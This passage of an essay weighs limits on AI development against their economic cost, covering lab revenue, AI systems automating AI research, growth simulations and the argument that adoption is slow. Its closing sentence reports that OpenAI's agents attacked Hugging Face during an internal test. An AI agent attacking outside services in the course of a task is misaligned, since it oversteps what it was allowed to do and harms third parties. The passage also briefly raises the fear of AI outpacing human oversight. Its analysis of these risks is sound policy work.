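Webb may be right about growth in the long run, but the sales figures don't fit well with a small premium for better models. Anthropic's revenue grew almost sixfold between February and November 2026, as it kept releasing more capable ones. Some of that growth came from people discovering what older models could do. But it seems unlikely that customers would spend $81 billion a year on models only as capable as GPT-4, which are now almost free. A cap at the level of today's models would at least let companies keep the coding agents they already use.

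### AI research by AI

AI companies use AI for research mainly inside their own laboratories. A limit on that use would barely affect today's customers, who could keep using the same models for other work. It could leave the models' coding skills, which customers want, intact and restrict only what a laboratory lets its agents do. Evaluators working inside the company could check that the laboratory complies. A customer might still use a purchased agent for AI research, but training a frontier model also takes an enormous amount of computing, which is easier to detect than the research itself.

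AI laboratories' own measures suggest that their use of AI to develop AI is growing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of programmers found that software releases rose much less than coding activity.

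OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

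If these measures are roughly right, a limit on AI research would cost little now and a great deal later. Sytsma estimated the value of developing agents that can copy themselves one year earlier than otherwise. The median was 40 to 70 percent of a year's output, depending on his discount rate, or about 5 percent for each month. If one of Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days delayed the whole process by the same amount, it would cost roughly 10 to 15 percent of a year's output. Waits before several successive models would cost more. However, researchers could use the time to make the agents safer, and Sytsma's estimate assumes that they are safe.

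The gain also depends on how much of the research AI agents do. In Sytsma's simulations, economies gain only a little if agents make up less than a quarter of researchers in every field. If agents make up 90 percent or more, annual growth is over 25 percentage points higher by 2045. A rule that kept people doing half of all research would therefore eliminate most of the modelled gain. It would also prevent the situation that many safety researchers fear most, in which AI improves faster than people can follow.

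This result comes from the model's assumption that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so that only a huge number of agents can keep up the pace of discovery. If experiments took a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of agents, the gain from full automation would be smaller, and so would the loss from limiting it.

### If adoption is slow, are limits necessary?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue against drastic limits on AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes can kill, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want evidence. Factories, for example, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. On this view, society has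 time to find and fix problems, and people can stay in control of AI without banning autonomy or capping capability.

They also expect companies that cannot control their AI to do badly in the market. The self-driving car company Waymo, for example, did well after developing its cars cautiously, while its less careful competitor Cruise failed. They think restricting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile, because fewer people could build defences. They prefer measures that help society withstand accidents and attacks.

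If adoption is slow, a cap on new models would also give up little economic value for years, because most of the gains in that time would come from existing models. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against limits therefore depends mainly on their claims that the danger is manageable and that restrictions do harm of their own, such as concentrating power. Someone who agreed with them about adoption could still support a cap as a precaution.

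The growth in AI revenue in 2026 is some evidence against slow adoption, although buying AI is much quicker than reorganising a business around it. The argument from slow adoption is weakest for research inside AI laboratories. A hospital may need ten years to trust a new AI system, but an AI company can use its own agents the week they are ready because it has no outside customer to persuade. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no one extra time to prepare.
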